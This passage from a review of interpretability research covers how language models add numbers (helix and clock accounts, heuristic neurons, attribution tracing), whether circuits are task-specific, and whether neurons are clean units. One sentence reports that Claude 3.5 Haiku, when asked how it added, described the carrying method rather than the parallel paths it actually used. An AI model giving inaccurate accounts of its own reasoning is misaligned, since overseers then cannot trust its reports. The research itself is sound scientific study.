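Proofs were the most informative test of the permutation accounts, because they revealed networks that the ρ-set account doesn't fit. They should also count against Sutter and colleagues' functions, since a proof would have to include everything the function computes. Proofs help little with XOR, because running the network on all four inputs is already about as short as a proof can be. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the examples used to find it change. That would remove differences between circuits that come from the choice of examples, but a stable circuit may not be the only valid one.

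The remaining option is to accept several explanations if each is useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable when they are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 75 circuits for copying text and found that circuits with different connections did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

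Which account is useful also depends on what researchers want to predict. For the permutation networks, the matrix and coset accounts both predict the right answers. Only the ρ-set account predicts which of two equally large representations a network will usually learn. Researchers found that almost half of the networks work differently only when they tried to prove the ρ-set account.

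## Do circuits like these appear in language models?

Arithmetic allows the closest comparison, because researchers already know several ways small networks add. But a language model learns to add from ordinary text, works in base ten without a modulus, and uses the same weights for everything else.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent. All three receive each of these numbers as a single symbol, as the small addition networks do.

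A Fourier transform of GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave with a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and a linear term. Their description has nine quantities: a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods, and the number itself. They call it a helix because each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, which the linear term stretches into a coil.

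They propose that the models add by the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles, in fractions of a turn, are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Possible answers at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 95 and 195 |

The longest wave, with period 100, nearly determines the answer by itself, but it places 94 and 96 only 3.6 degrees from 95, which makes them hard to tell apart. A single frequency has the same problem modulo 113. The wave with period 10 places them 36 degrees from 95. The line can separate 95 from 195, which have the same angle on both waves.

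To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activations with the helix for the original one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They compared this with inserting the actual activations, the first nine principal components, or a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest effect at any layer:

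| Task | Actual activations | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix does best on addition and subtraction. PCA does better on the last three tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the original helix probably doesn't work just because nine quantities are enough to fit anything.

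In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one, though they suspect the neurons use the angle formulas. Yip and colleagues explained this step in small networks with an integral. Without an explanation of it in GPT-J, the evidence for the clock algorithm covers its inputs and outputs but not the addition itself. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

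### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on the four basic arithmetic operations, and argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large number of partial rules, rather than a single algorithm or memorised sums.

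In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the neuron layers kept 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer, when everything else was set to its average. In the circuit's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of 158 along with those of about thirty other answers. Other neurons raise the logits of other sets of answers, and many of them add a little to the logit of the correct one. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Switching off the neurons for one pattern hurt performance more on problems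 that fit the pattern than on others.

The matching was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted as matching a rule if its strongest inputs overlapped with the rule's by more than 60 percent. A list of rules also doesn't explain how a neuron detects that a result lies between 150 and 180 before the model has produced it.

### Two paths for one sum

Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with the features of a transcoder, which imitates the neurons using more units, with fewer active at a time. They then followed the connections between active features.

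Researchers found that the model adds the two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other works only on the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

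The tracing was done in detail on single prompts, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged over many prompts. It is also slow. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

### Where the three accounts agree

All three accounts separate the last digit of the answer from its approximate size. On the helix, the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, while the line and the longest wave encode the size. A neuron that takes the period-10 wave as input responds to every tenth number, which Nikankin and colleagues would class as a rule about remainders. A neuron that takes the longest wave as input responds to a range of numbers.

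Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe what the neurons do. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves in a, b and a + b to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and replacing the actual inputs with these fits preserved about 75 percent of the performance. But each fit has 27 adjustable coefficients, which is enough to describe many of the partial rules too.

The accounts still differ on how models compute the last digit. A clock adds two angles by the same procedure whatever the digits are. A lookup table has a separate entry for each pair of digits, so 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 use different entries although both sums end in 5. Anthropic found features for particular pairs, which suggests a table. However, training a transcoder to keep few features active biases it towards finding table entries, and parameter decomposition would probably have the same bias in the addition network's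 embedding. Deciding between the two would require an intervention that causes different errors in a clock than in a table, and none of the three studies includes one. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may combine the clock with other methods.

### Are arithmetic circuits separate from language circuits?

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026), Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano studied whether different tasks use separate circuits in five open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. For each of ten tasks, they ranked the model's connections with EAP-IG, kept the top 2.5 percent as the circuit, and tested whether that circuit could perform another task.

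Circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but a task that only required spelling out the same expression gave a different circuit, so the operation mattered more than the symbols. Circuits for grammar and word meaning did poorly on arithmetic, and arithmetic circuits did poorly on grammar and word meaning. Finding the first part of an expression to calculate is similar to finding the innermost phrase of a sentence, but even these two tasks did not share a usable circuit.

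The separation is less clean than these results suggest. With the top 2.5 percent of connections, Llama 3.1 8B's circuit for spelling out expressions could also do arithmetic reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the circuit contained unnecessary connections, since the effect weakened when they kept only as many as each task needed. They also warn that a few shared connections may matter a great deal even when two circuits overlap little. Their test shows only that an arithmetic circuit isn't enough for grammar. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, who removed individual frequencies, they did not remove the arithmetic circuit to check whether the model could still handle grammar.

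The circuit for calculating an expression could not fully perform the task of finding which part to calculate first. This supports the view that the models use a bag of heuristics, since they may not work through an expression step by step.

### Does anyone need to change the basis?

The Local Interaction Basis, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are all based on the assumption that individual neurons are poor units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason, that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the usual explanation. Several studies from 2026 challenge the assumption that neurons are poor units.

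Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored every unit's effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring units and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole gap, and removing them nearly eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

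Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of a neuron layer after its final matrix, where the coordinates have no special role, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

The connections are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80 percent of the effect. They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but steering the "state" group did not change its top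 answer.

In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, suggested that about 90 percent of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent could not yet be explained. Cammarata suggests that many neurons appear to mix jobs because of how they grew during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

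*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons write to the residual stream rather than what activates them. A neuron always adds the same direction, scaled by its activation, so one that served two unrelated concepts would add a bit of both each time. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two apparently unrelated concepts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

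They read these directions with the J-lens, a tool that averages Jacobians over many positions to find which words a direction makes more likely. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average. A direction whose purpose no word expresses might also be hard to read this way.

### How much can a model do without?

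In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

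They call the effect of the removal modest, but a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training. In the 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5 percent was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training. The figure could be quite different for a much larger model.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grow, but the number rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern. These results are consistent with the 200 neurons for choosing between "is" and "are", because one grammatical choice is a tiny part of predicting the next word. But they mean that a complete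 account of even one prediction would involve a huge number of neurons, however clear each one is.

Even if every neuron had a single job, the residual stream could still contain superposition. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons that all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so most of their directions must overlap with others. The recent studies are evidence against tangled neurons, but they don't rule out superposition elsewhere. The Local Interaction Basis, which showed no clear modules in GPT-2 small, described both the stream and the neurons.

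Dividing a network into good units also explains only part of how it works. Most neurons in the modulo 113 network use a single frequency, so they were already good units for dividing it, but their role became clear only after Nanda and colleagues described them as waves. In language models too, neurons may be good enough for locating a circuit, but we may need another description to explain what it computes.

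### Training a model to have simple circuits

Another approach is to make the connections sparse during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could connect to only a few others.

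They trained these models on Python code and looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they replaced as many activations as they could with their averages while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

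The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons, five coordinates of the residual stream and part of one attention head. One neuron detects any quotation mark and the other distinguishes single from double. The head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.

Another circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. From this explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long text would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes, and it did. The pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers likewise follows from the explanation of how it works.

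A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. However, larger models with the same number of nonzero weights offered a better balance between ability and circuit simplicity.

Simple circuits in a specially trained model may not resemble those in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model and learned maps between their activations, so that changing a feature in the sparse model would produce a matching change in the ordinary one. They describe these results as preliminary. An earlier design from Anthropic gives reason for caution. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the design raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35 to 60 percent,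 but may have made other features harder to find.

### What carries over from small networks

The claim that the same circuits recur has the narrowest support. Networks trained on modular addition and language models both represent numbers as waves, and interventions show that the language models use these waves. But the periods in language models come from base ten instead of varying with the random initialization, as they do in the small networks. Nobody has yet found, in a language model, the step that adds the angles or the groups of neurons, one for each frequency, that make the small network's circuits separable. There is no comparable evidence for the permutation circuits.

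There is more evidence that the same methods work, at least those that start from a specific hypothesis or task. The Fourier transform picked out useful periods in GPT-J, and swapping activations confirmed that they matter. EAP-IG, which researchers had checked on planted circuits, gave broadly similar groupings of tasks across five language models. Methods that try to divide a whole network without such a starting point have done less well. For example, parameter decomposition found many interpretable parts in a small language model, but its account of the model failed when parts were removed adversarially.

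Practical uses may not need a complete decomposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on decomposing models completely and now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

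It is harder to test whether studying small networks taught researchers useful habits, because nobody can compare the field with one that never studied such networks. But some later work draws on them directly. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock hypothesis from Nanda and colleagues, and without it they might have stopped at the observation that numbers lie on a helix. The hypothesis could also lead researchers to look for a clock where a table of digits would explain the results equally well.

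Early examples can also mislead researchers. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, now thinks the team misread it. The circuit seemed to show InceptionV1 storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later use, but no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata attributes the network's tangled late layers to its architecture. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.
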